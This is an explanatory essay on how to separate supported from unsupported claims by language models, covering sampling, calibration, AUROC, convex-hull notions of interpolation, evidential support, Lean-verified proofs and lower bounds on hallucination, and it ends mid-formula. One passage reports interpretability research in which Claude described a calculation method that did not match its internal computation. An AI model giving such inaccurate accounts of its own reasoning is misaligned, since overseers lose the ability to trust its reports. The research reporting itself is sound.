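# Telling supported interpolation from unsupported extrapolation in what language models assert

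## Where a model's claims come from and what could support them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to look things up. A typical answer contains several claims, or statements that somebody could check. Some claims repeat what many texts agree on, while others are guesses written in the same fluent, assured style. Researchers have looked for something measurable that separates the two. They count how often a fact appears in the training text, measure how far a question lies from that text, ask the same question many times and compare the answers, inspect the model's internal states, check claims against retrieved documents, or ask the model for a confidence figure.

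Suppose a model is asked in what year Isaac Newton became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, and in what year Hanne Orlik took up the chair of botany at a small provincial university. Newton's year is 1669, and a great many books and web pages give it. Orlik is invented, but suppose that she took up the chair in 1931 and that one obituary in a local newspaper records the date. All the model answers below about her or Newton are also invented.

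Models treat real people much as they would treat Orlik. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Three chatbots also gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. The researchers note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday or dissertation title wrong.

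### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for the company's model, Claude. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again. Sampling yields a single year whether the probability is concentrated on one year or spread over many. After "Newton became Lucasian Professor in", the token "1669" might have a probability of 0.97. After "Orlik took up the chair in", the probability might be spread over thirty different years, with 0.15 on 1927, 0.12 on 1931 and less on each of the others.

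Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. That number reflects the answer's length and wording as well as the model's confidence in the claim. Each extra token tends to lower the product, and the same year can follow "took up the chair", "became professor" or a dozen other wordings that split the probability among them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before they measure how much the answers vary.

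A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the most likely one. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, according to the programming site Real Python. Suppose only two years are candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at 2 they are 62% and 38%. At a low enough temperature, 1927 could therefore appear nearly every time somebody asks about Orlik, even though the evidence for it is just as weak as before. Anthropic warns that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs. Some vendors have withdrawn the setting.

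### What pretraining leaves in the weights

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a training program runs through a huge body of text and nudges the weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the sentences are not labeled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns. Birthdays follow no such patterns, and OpenAI compares the problem to labeling photographs of pets by the pet's date of birth, where a program would keep making errors however advanced it was. A later stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and sometimes declines to.

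Facts that follow no pattern take up space in a model's parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that storing the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits, enough to pick one year out of some 500, and that reasoning cannot reduce this, because nothing else implies the year. Orlik's year is a fact of this sort. One such fact uses very little of a trillion-parameter model's capacity, but there are very many of them. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one of that person's genuine papers, systems, affiliations or co-authors.

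The missing year may have appeared in the training text. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model's memory never covered from facts that it covered too coarsely. If each fact has K equally likely answers, storing it without loss takes log₂ K bits, or 9 bits for 512 possible years. A model with only 6 bits per fact must get some of them wrong, including some that appeared in training. This calculation assumes the facts have no structure, so it is a worst case.

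A model may also have a fact stored in its weights but fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet the strongest models could not recall 25–33% of them from ordinary questions without first writing out intermediate steps, known as thinking or reasoning. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not produce directly. Rare facts were almost as well encoded as popular ones but much harder to recall.

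These results conflict less with Li's than they seem to, because developers have much more reason to include Wikipedia in training data than an obituary in a local newspaper. For Orlik, the likelier explanation is still that the model never stored the fact.

### Three places where support can lie

A claim is supported when evidence gives good reason to believe it, either because the evidence states the claim or because a checkable inference leads from one to the other. For a model's claim, that evidence can be in the training text, as with the date 1669 in the Newton example, or in documents included in the model's input. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages relevant to the question and places them in the context window, the text the model can draw on while it writes. If the search finds a university yearbook that records Orlik's appointment, the model no longer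 depends on what its weights retain. Retrieved passages can reduce errors greatly. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the accompanying passages in their experiments because recent models made too few errors to study when they had them. However, a poor search can return an unsuitable passage, such as one about a different Orlik.

A derivation can also support a claim. Suppose no document gives the year Orlik took the chair, but one says she was 34 at the time and another says she was born on 1 January 1897. The year must be 1931, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Some derivations need no outside facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and got "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. A reader can follow every step of that count, which isn't possible with a recalled date.

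A reader cannot tell from the sentence "Hanne Orlik took up the chair in 1931" whether the model copied the year from a yearbook, recalled it, worked it out or guessed it correctly. Asking the model doesn't settle the question, because its explanation may not match what it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes research into the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to approximate the sum and another to determine the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. When given a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Their tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so this suggests, but does not prove, that the calculation never happened.

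The hidden process is sometimes sound. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers could see it combine "Dallas is in Texas" with "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped Texas for California inside the model, the output changed to Sacramento. The same work suggests why a model might invent answers about a half-familiar name. Claude declined by default to answer about "Michael Batkin", a name it did not recognise, while a recognised name such as Michael Jordan switched the refusal off. The refusal can also switch off when a model recognises a name but has nothing else stored about the person, and the model then invents an answer. A model that has seen Orlik mentioned in a few footnotes could therefore be more likely to invent an answer than one that has never seen the name.

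### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

Entropy, one of three measures that recur in research on these signals, describes how spread out a set of probabilities is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers and expressed in bits. If all eight answers to the Newton question are 1669, the entropy is 0. If eight answers to the Orlik question give four different years twice each, every year has a share of 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits. If seven of the eight give 1927, the entropy falls to 0.54 bits even though 1927 is wrong.

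Measuring calibration, unlike measuring entropy, requires an answer key, because calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out right. If a model attaches 80% to each of 100 claims and 80 are correct, those probabilities are calibrated. If 55 are correct, the model is overconfident by 25 points. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining itself pushes models towards calibration. They reprint OpenAI's figures showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

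AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order (0.6 against 0.7 is not), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and scoring every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1.

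AUROC measures how well scores rank claims by safety, not how safe any one claim is. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.75, even though a correct answer would then have a confidence of 9%. Conversely, a model that assigns 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its scores can't show whether the claim about Newton or the one about Orlik is more likely to be wrong. An editor with time to check twenty claims out of a hundred needs a ranking to choose them, but deciding whether to print Orlik's year unchecked requires a calibrated probability.

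In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that output length ranked answers by correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. Length is not a probability, but given answers already marked right or wrong, one could convert lengths into probabilities by counting how often answers of each length were correct. The conversion would hold only while conditions stayed the same, and a change in conditions can even reverse such a relationship. In one model with 8 billion parameters, Althoubi found that a higher probability for the answer was associated with correctness when reasoning was off and with error when it was on.

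### Four things that go by the name of hallucination

Writers on language models use "hallucination" for failures that have little in common. Farquhar and colleagues single out confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D. A model that dates Orlik's appointment to 1927, then 1934, then 1929 is also confabulating.

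If it answers 1927 every time, perhaps because a much-copied web page has a misprint, the mistake is a consistent error, and asking again won't expose it as it would an error that varies. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count an error as consistent only if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Across nine models of different sizes, they found that errors that varied were much rarer in larger models, while consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

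A claim can also contradict a document in the model's context, as when the yearbook gives 1931 and the model answers 1927. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls this intrinsic hallucination and treats it as separate from whether the claim is true. In one example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but still a failure, because it contradicts the document. The paper also describes the converse, in which a model whose training text ended in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics. That answer was out of date by late 2024 but consistent with the model's training text.

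The fourth kind is easy to miss because the claim is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes an automatic summary that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the source article never gave the year. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of what summarisers add without support from the source is true. The election year presumably had support in the training text, though not in the article. If a model that had never been given the obituary guessed 1931 for Orlik and happened to be right, its claim would have no support anywhere. A test that scores only truth would mark that guess correct, even though the model's next guess would probably be wrong.

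The four overlap. When a model gives a year that contradicts the yearbook, it may give a different year each time it is asked or the same wrong year every time, and one kind of check can catch the error while another misses it.

### Doubt that evidence would remove, and doubt that it would not

Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from something the model lacks and more evidence would reduce it. Adding the yearbook to the input, for example, would remove the doubt about Orlik. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with more evidence, like the doubt about the next toss of a fair coin. In language, it often comes from the question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two examples, ambiguous wording and questions with several equally valid answers. Suppose the university appointed Orlik in 1930 and she began work in 1931. A user who asks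 when she "became professor" could mean either date, and even a complete archive would not show which one the user meant.

The user could, however. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that a chatbot can ask a clarifying question, which turns supposedly irreducible doubt into the reducible kind. They also show that published definitions of the two terms conflict. For example, a learner may have narrowed a coin's behavior down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain. The two kinds are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate them. When repeated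 answers about Orlik split between 1930 and 1931, we cannot tell from the split alone whether the model lacks the yearbook or the question needs rewording.

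## What interpolation and extrapolation mean when the data are text

Statisticians call an estimate interpolation when it stays within the evidence and extrapolation when it goes beyond it. The distinction is clearest for a curve fitted to points on a graph. Suppose measurements at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give y = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The line y = x passes through all four points. Using it to estimate y at x = 2.5 is interpolation, because 2.5 lies between measured values, while using it at x = 8 is extrapolation, because 8 lies beyond them.

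Extrapolation is risky because curves that fit the same data can differ widely outside its range. The curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)/10 passes through the same four points as the line y = x, since the added term is zero at each of them. The line and the curve nearly agree at 2.5, where they give 2.5 and 2.56, but at 8 they give 8 and 92, and the four measurements provide no reason to prefer either.

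Interpolation can also be wrong. Multiplying the product by 10 instead of dividing it gives a curve that still passes through the four points but reaches 8.1 at x = 2.5. Anyone who trusts the line there is assuming that the quantity doesn't fluctuate widely between measurements. That assumption has to come from knowing what the quantity is, not just from 2.5 lying between measured points.

### The convex hull

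Before researchers can say that one text lies between others, they have to turn each text into a list of numbers and treat the list as the coordinates of a point. One such list is an embedding, which a model computes from the text. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

"Between" then needs a definition in many dimensions, and the usual one relies on the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call it interpolation when a new point falls inside the hull of the data and extrapolation when it falls outside. A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the data points, with weights that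 are never negative and add up to 1. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, have a computer search for such weights without constructing the hull, and count the point as outside if none exist.

Suppose the data are three points, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The point (1, 1) is inside the triangle they form, because it is half of the first plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) is outside, even though 3 is within the data's range on both axes, because its coordinates add up to 6 and those of the data never add up to more than 4. A point is outside if it lies beyond all the data in even one direction, including slanted ones. With more dimensions, there are more directions in which a new point can lie beyond the data.

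Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). It concerns N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions, and the chance that one more point drawn the same way lands in the convex hull of the first N. As Balestriero and colleagues quote it, when d grows this chance tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. The threshold is 3.2 points at 10 dimensions and about 11 trillion at 100.

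The figure for 10 dimensions can't be right, since a hull in ten dimensions needs at least 11 points to have any volume. The threshold is also too low in the limit of large d, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the error. It seems to belong to a related question, whether all N points are corners of their own hull. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, show that with (d/2x)^(d/2) points, the chance that a new point lands in the hull approaches e^(−x) as d grows. An even chance, where x is 0.693, takes very roughly 20,000 points at 10 dimensions and 8 × 10^92 at 100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

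The correction matters because large language models train on trillions of tokens, which could supply eleven trillion points but not 8 × 10^92. The count also depends on the shape of the data, and nobody knows what shape text makes in an embedding. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives a threshold of about 2.14^d for points spread evenly through a solid cube in d dimensions, or about 2,000 points for 10 dimensions and 10^33 for 100. In 100 dimensions, the counts for two simple shapes therefore differ by a factor of about 10^60, though neither is attainable.

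Experiments on images support the same conclusion. Balestriero and colleagues passed photographs through ResNet-18, a neural network that turns each one into 512 numbers, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test photographs from the ImageNet collection fell in the hull of a million training photographs. This dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. In their simulations, it didn't help if the data occupied a thin, curved sheet within the larger space, as real data might. Even for points along a single winding curve, keeping new points inside the hull took exponentially more data as the curve bent through more dimensions. The amount needed depended on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that held the data.

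Yet image classifiers do very well on new photographs, so by this definition nearly all their success comes from extrapolation. A language model's answers about Newton and Orlik would likewise both be extrapolation, and a label that applies to every claim has an AUROC of 0.5.

Barbiero and colleagues took a more favorable view of the hull after studying 109 public classification data sets, finding it relevant to how well models handle new cases. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because some of those data sets had as few as two features, and with few features a fair number of test points can fall on each side of the boundary. Barbiero and colleagues also concede that a point just outside the hull can be easier to predict than one inside it where data are sparse, and that the hull is useless once the dimensions outnumber the data points.

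The answer also depends on how we turn the text into numbers. If the list records a 1 for each dictionary word that a sentence contains and a 0 for each word that it lacks, every sentence is a corner of a many-dimensional cube. No corner is a weighted average of other corners, so any sentence with a new combination of words is outside the hull, whether it is about Newton or Orlik and whether it is true or false. If the list instead records only the length of each sentence, almost every new sentence is inside the hull, even though the sentences and the evidence for them are the same.

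### Who chooses the distance

One remedy is to accept points that fall only slightly outside the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) describes an enlarged hull that other researchers proposed for software that uses a learned model to make plans. Such software might pick a chemotherapy regimen subject to a limit on predicted toxicity. Without further restrictions, it may pick a regimen unlike any in the data, where the prediction is poor. The enlarged hull limits it to regimens within a "user-supplied" radius of the original hull.

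A user who can find out the true toxicity of some regimens can tell whether a radius is too large. For text, a radius of 0.5 in an embedding has no meaning by itself, because if every coordinate were multiplied by ten, the same radius would admit fewer texts. Detectors of unusual inputs also need a cutoff that someone has to set.

A useful boundary based on the support of the training distribution still requires someone to choose a cutoff. "Support" here is a mathematical term that has nothing to do with evidence. It means every text to which the distribution gives a probability above zero. If the distribution covers only the sequences that actually occur in the training text, nearly every question a user types is outside its support. If it covers everything that the people who wrote the training text might have written, nearly every sentence is inside, including false ones, because people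 write false sentences. To draw a boundary between these extremes, someone must pick a probability below which a text counts as outside.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses distance from the training text, but measures how much models can disagree within that distance. It considers all models of a given type that assign identical next-token probabilities after every prefix, or opening stretch of text, seen in training. The extrapolation uncertainty at δ is the largest difference between any two of these models' next-token probabilities after a prefix up to a distance δ from the training text. It ranges from 0, when the two models give the same probabilities, to 1, when no token has a chance under both. The line and the curve earlier show the same idea, since they matched at all four measured points but were 84 apart at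 x = 8.

The uncertainty measures disagreement between models, not their error, though Cen and colleagues describe it as the worst performance of perfectly trained models. Suppose all the models that match on the training text put their whole probability on 1927 for Orlik's appointment, when the correct year is 1931. Every model is wrong, but the uncertainty for that question is 0. If one model moved all its probability to 1931, the uncertainty would rise to 1, even though that model would now be right.

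The researcher chooses both δ and how to measure distance. Cen and colleagues suggest Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. If each word counts as one token, "The drug is safe in pregnancy" is at distance 1 from "The drug is unsafe in pregnancy" and at distance 6, the maximum, from "Pregnant women can take the drug". Setting δ at 1 therefore includes the contradiction and excludes the paraphrase. An embedding would probably bring the paraphrase closer, but the result would then depend on which embedding is used.

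The method that Cen and colleagues propose for lowering the uncertainty can do so by removing information from the prefix. Before predicting each token, their system makes random changes to the prefix, such as inserting synonyms. One version replaces each of the last few tokens with a random one 90% of the time. For this version, their formula limits the uncertainty to 0.2 when the prefix is one token away from the training text. At five tokens the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. If the last few tokens contain the name Orlik, the replacement will usually have removed it.

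They also prove that the uncertainty falls to zero if the random changes treat every unfamiliar prefix exactly as they treat some familiar one. A system that handled "Orlik took up the chair in" the same way as "Newton took up the chair in" would have to give the same probabilities for the year that completes each sentence. In experiments with three fairly small models, the method usually brought generated text closer to human writing, even on kinds of text that the models hadn't been trained on. This result is useful for fluency but doesn't show whether the sentences are true.

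### Whether the evidence settles the claim

The alternative is to drop geometry and define interpolation and extrapolation by evidence. The argument for this is that people generally want the distinction so they can tell which of a model's claims they have good reason to believe. An engineer, though, may only need to predict how a model's average accuracy will change when its input changes from news articles to medical notes. A measure of distance could work well there as a predictor of error, just as a patient's age helps to predict illness without being an illness.

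The next premise is that readers cannot use any distance between a question and the training text to decide which claims to believe. A model asked when Newton became Lucasian Professor could answer 1669 or 1670. The question is equally far from the training text either way, but only 1669 has good evidence behind it. Zhu and Burer's method partly addresses this by building the hull from inputs and outputs together, which reduced error in most of their tests. But including the answer would barely separate these two, because 1669 and 1670 are adjacent numbers and the sentences containing them are nearly identical.

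A better distance measure might separate supported claims from unsupported ones. But to place every supported claim near the training text and every unsupported one far from it, the measure would have to depend on the evidence for each claim. It would then be the evidential definition restated in terms of distance.

The difference between 1669 and 1670 lies in the evidence, since books and web pages give 1669 and contradict 1670. Evidence can also support a claim that no document states. Adding Orlik's age at her appointment to her year of birth gave 1931, though no document stated that year. So a claim is supported interpolation if the available evidence, taken together and in agreement, settles it directly or by a sound inference. It is unsupported extrapolation if it goes beyond that evidence and no sound inference leads from the evidence to the claim. If one newspaper gave 1931 for Orlik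 and an equally good one gave 1930, neither year would be settled. A university register found next week could settle the year, which would change the claim's status without changing its wording.

A serious objection is that the definition relies on a standard of sound inference but doesn't supply one. One reader accepts a single obituary as enough to establish the year, while another insists on the university's own records. A third thinks a guess is good enough because professors usually get their chairs at around forty. If each reader may choose the standard, the evidential definition has an adjustable setting just as the enlarged hull does, but without a number to specify it, as the radius does for the hull.

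The other definitions need a standard of inference too. Choosing the line over the curve at x = 2.5 took an assumption about how the quantity behaves, and trusting predictions inside a radius takes an assumption about how fast they get worse. More importantly, people can agree on a standard of inference before they know which claims will pass it. The clearest example is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, so whether a proof is accepted doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

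Even in formal mathematics, a computer check doesn't guarantee that a statement means what its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean, these whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The computer still accepts it as well-formed, so a person has to notice that it isn't Fermat's theorem.

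The post also discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Lean's kernel therefore checked only the corollary, and support for the conjecture rests on the written argument.

No standard justifies itself. Lean proofs start from axioms that mathematicians accept without proof, and anyone who doubts the axioms can doubt everything that follows from them. Standards outside mathematics are much less exact, and two careful historians may disagree over the same obituary. The evidential definition doesn't settle such cases, but the historians can at least identify what they disagree about, such as whether local newspapers got dates right, and check it.

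### Novelty and support

Here, a claim is familiar if the training text already states it in some wording, and novel if it doesn't. If support is a matter of evidence, there are supported and unsupported claims of both kinds.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Newton's date of birth | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon |
| Novel | The Riemann hypothesis is a theorem | A made-up career for Hanne Orlik |

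Newton's birth is well documented, but reference works give two dates for it, 25 December 1642 and 4 January 1643. A program that only compared the strings would report a conflict. England still used the Julian calendar, which then ran ten days behind the Gregorian calendar used in much of Europe. A reader who knows this can infer that the sources agree, so either date is supported as long as the calendar is clear. A model that answered 25 December 1643 would be wrong, even though that day and that year both appear in the sources.

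The claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is just as familiar. It is well within the training text by any measure of distance, but how often people repeat it doesn't show that it is true, because most of them never checked. The wall is less than 10 metres wide, and from the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, the finest detail the eye can separate is about 110 kilometres across. A long line can be visible when it is thinner than that, but not ten thousand times thinner. The training text also contains many corrections of the myth, so a model may well get the answer right. The evidence that lets it do so comes from the geometry and from reports by people who have looked.

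The made-up biography is hard to judge because some of its claims are better supported than others. Suppose a model that has never seen the obituary writes that Orlik was a botanist, that she had studied botany at university, and that she took up her chair in 1927 after six years in Vienna. The user said in the question that she held a chair of botany, which supports the first claim. The second is likely because professors have usually studied their subject, so "she had probably studied botany" would be supported, but the flat statement goes a little too far. Nothing supports the date or the years in Vienna. Yet the whole passage resembles thousands of real obituaries, so a generous radius would include it.

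According to the Riemann hypothesis, the zeta function is zero only at some known "trivial" points and at points whose real part is 1/2. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The sentence that states it was therefore familiar long before anyone could prove it. A model that wrote in 2025 that the hypothesis was true would have been right, but without sufficient support. Computers had checked a vast number of zeros, which made the hypothesis likely but did not settle it for the rest.

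On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The standard for judging it was already public. Sixteen months earlier, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The Xena post, which gave tests for Lean proofs, had appeared eight days before the release.

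Mathematicians then ran the tests. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled, that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, and that separately written checkers accepted it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, which rules out a mistake like the false version of Fermat. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof, which answers the worry that a flaw in Lean's logic might have let an error through.

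A proof that no one had found in over 160 years seems as clear a case of geometric extrapolation as any. Yet it counts as interpolation under the evidential definition, because it starts from accepted axioms and a published library and reaches its conclusion by steps that anyone with a large enough computer can check.

People could not, however, follow those steps in the ordinary way. Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, as of 22 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page draft guide that still leaves thirteen steps to the Lean code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that some mathematicians doubt how useful such proofs are. Their complaint is fair,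 since explanation is much of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't weaken the reason for believing the theorem. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, and a day later Rubinstein reported that six separate kernels had accepted that version too.

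## Counting the evidence in the training data

If support depends on evidence, the model's training data is an obvious place to look for it. Someone with access to that data could count the documents that give 1669 for Newton and those that give 1931 for Orlik, and might find many thousands for Newton and one for Orlik. Researchers have mostly counted how often a topic or phrase appears, which is easier. These counts predict a model's average accuracy fairly well but are much less useful for judging any one claim.

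### Accuracy on rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) were among the first to make such counts on a large scale, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They took questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For a question like "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a program counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

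Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters and public training text, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. The many facts that appear only rarely are called long-tail knowledge.

To check whether obscure questions are just harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human accuracy on Natural Questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, though they had the background text in front of them and the model did not. In a stronger test, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4, then trained it again after deleting every relevant document for a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had started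 with many relevant documents but changed little on those that had started with few, because the first model had mostly got those wrong too.

Many of the documents counted as "relevant" don't fully answer the question. When the researchers read 300 of them, only 33% contained enough information to answer it, and another 27% contained some. The program also needs the correct answer to count documents, so a reader who has only the model's answer can't use it. Counting all documents that mention Dante, with or without Florence, doesn't require the answer. But that simpler count no longer correlated with accuracy among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times, and those are the facts a reader would most want to check. Even a high count doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since BLOOM still got over 40% of the questions wrong at around 10,000 relevant documents.

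Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across model sizes that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Newer models have improved in other ways, but Shah and Kathrotia's 2026 review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, still describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. They used citation counts as a proxy for how often each paper appears in the training text. Error rates fell from above 98% for rarely cited papers to below 37% for highly cited ones.

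That error rate counts omitted names as well as invented ones. If A, B and C wrote a paper and the model answers A, B and D, then the omitted C and the invented D are two errors among four names, and the rate is 50%. Zhong and colleagues concluded from a multiple-choice version of the test that the models had mostly stored who wrote obscure papers but could not recall it. Calderon and colleagues found much the same for facts from Wikipedia.

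### Estimating what the text leaves out

Counts can also help estimate how much the training text does not contain. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once.

If a training text contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them concern people it mentions only once, then a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being about someone who doesn't appear in the other 999. The next statement from the same source should have roughly the same chance of being about someone the text doesn't mention.

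Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. In the birthday example it is 200/1,000, or 0.2. Because the divisor counts statements rather than people, the rate can differ from the share of people who appear only once. If the other 800 statements covered 80 famous people ten times each, 71% of the people would appear only once, but the rate would still be 0.2.

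### The lower bounds on error

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned the Good-Turing estimate into a minimum error rate. Roughly, a model that has learned to match its source must make about a fifth of its birthday statements about people it has never read about, because the source does. It has no information about those birthdays, so nearly all of these statements will be false. With a probability of at least 99%, their bound is

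error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of true statements of the given type, H is the number of plausible false ones and n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration here means the mismatch between the probabilities with which the model produces statements and how often such statements occur in the source.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that everything in the training text is true, and that the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes. It also assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and that, given the training text, all statements absent from it are equally likely to be true. The argument depends heavily on this last assumption, which defines what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts.

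Birthdays turn out to be a poor fit for this version. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term 300F/H is 0.82, which wipes out a singleton rate of 0.2. The bound works better for facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as what a stranger had for lunch, where and why. The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues repairs this, and also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know":

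error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

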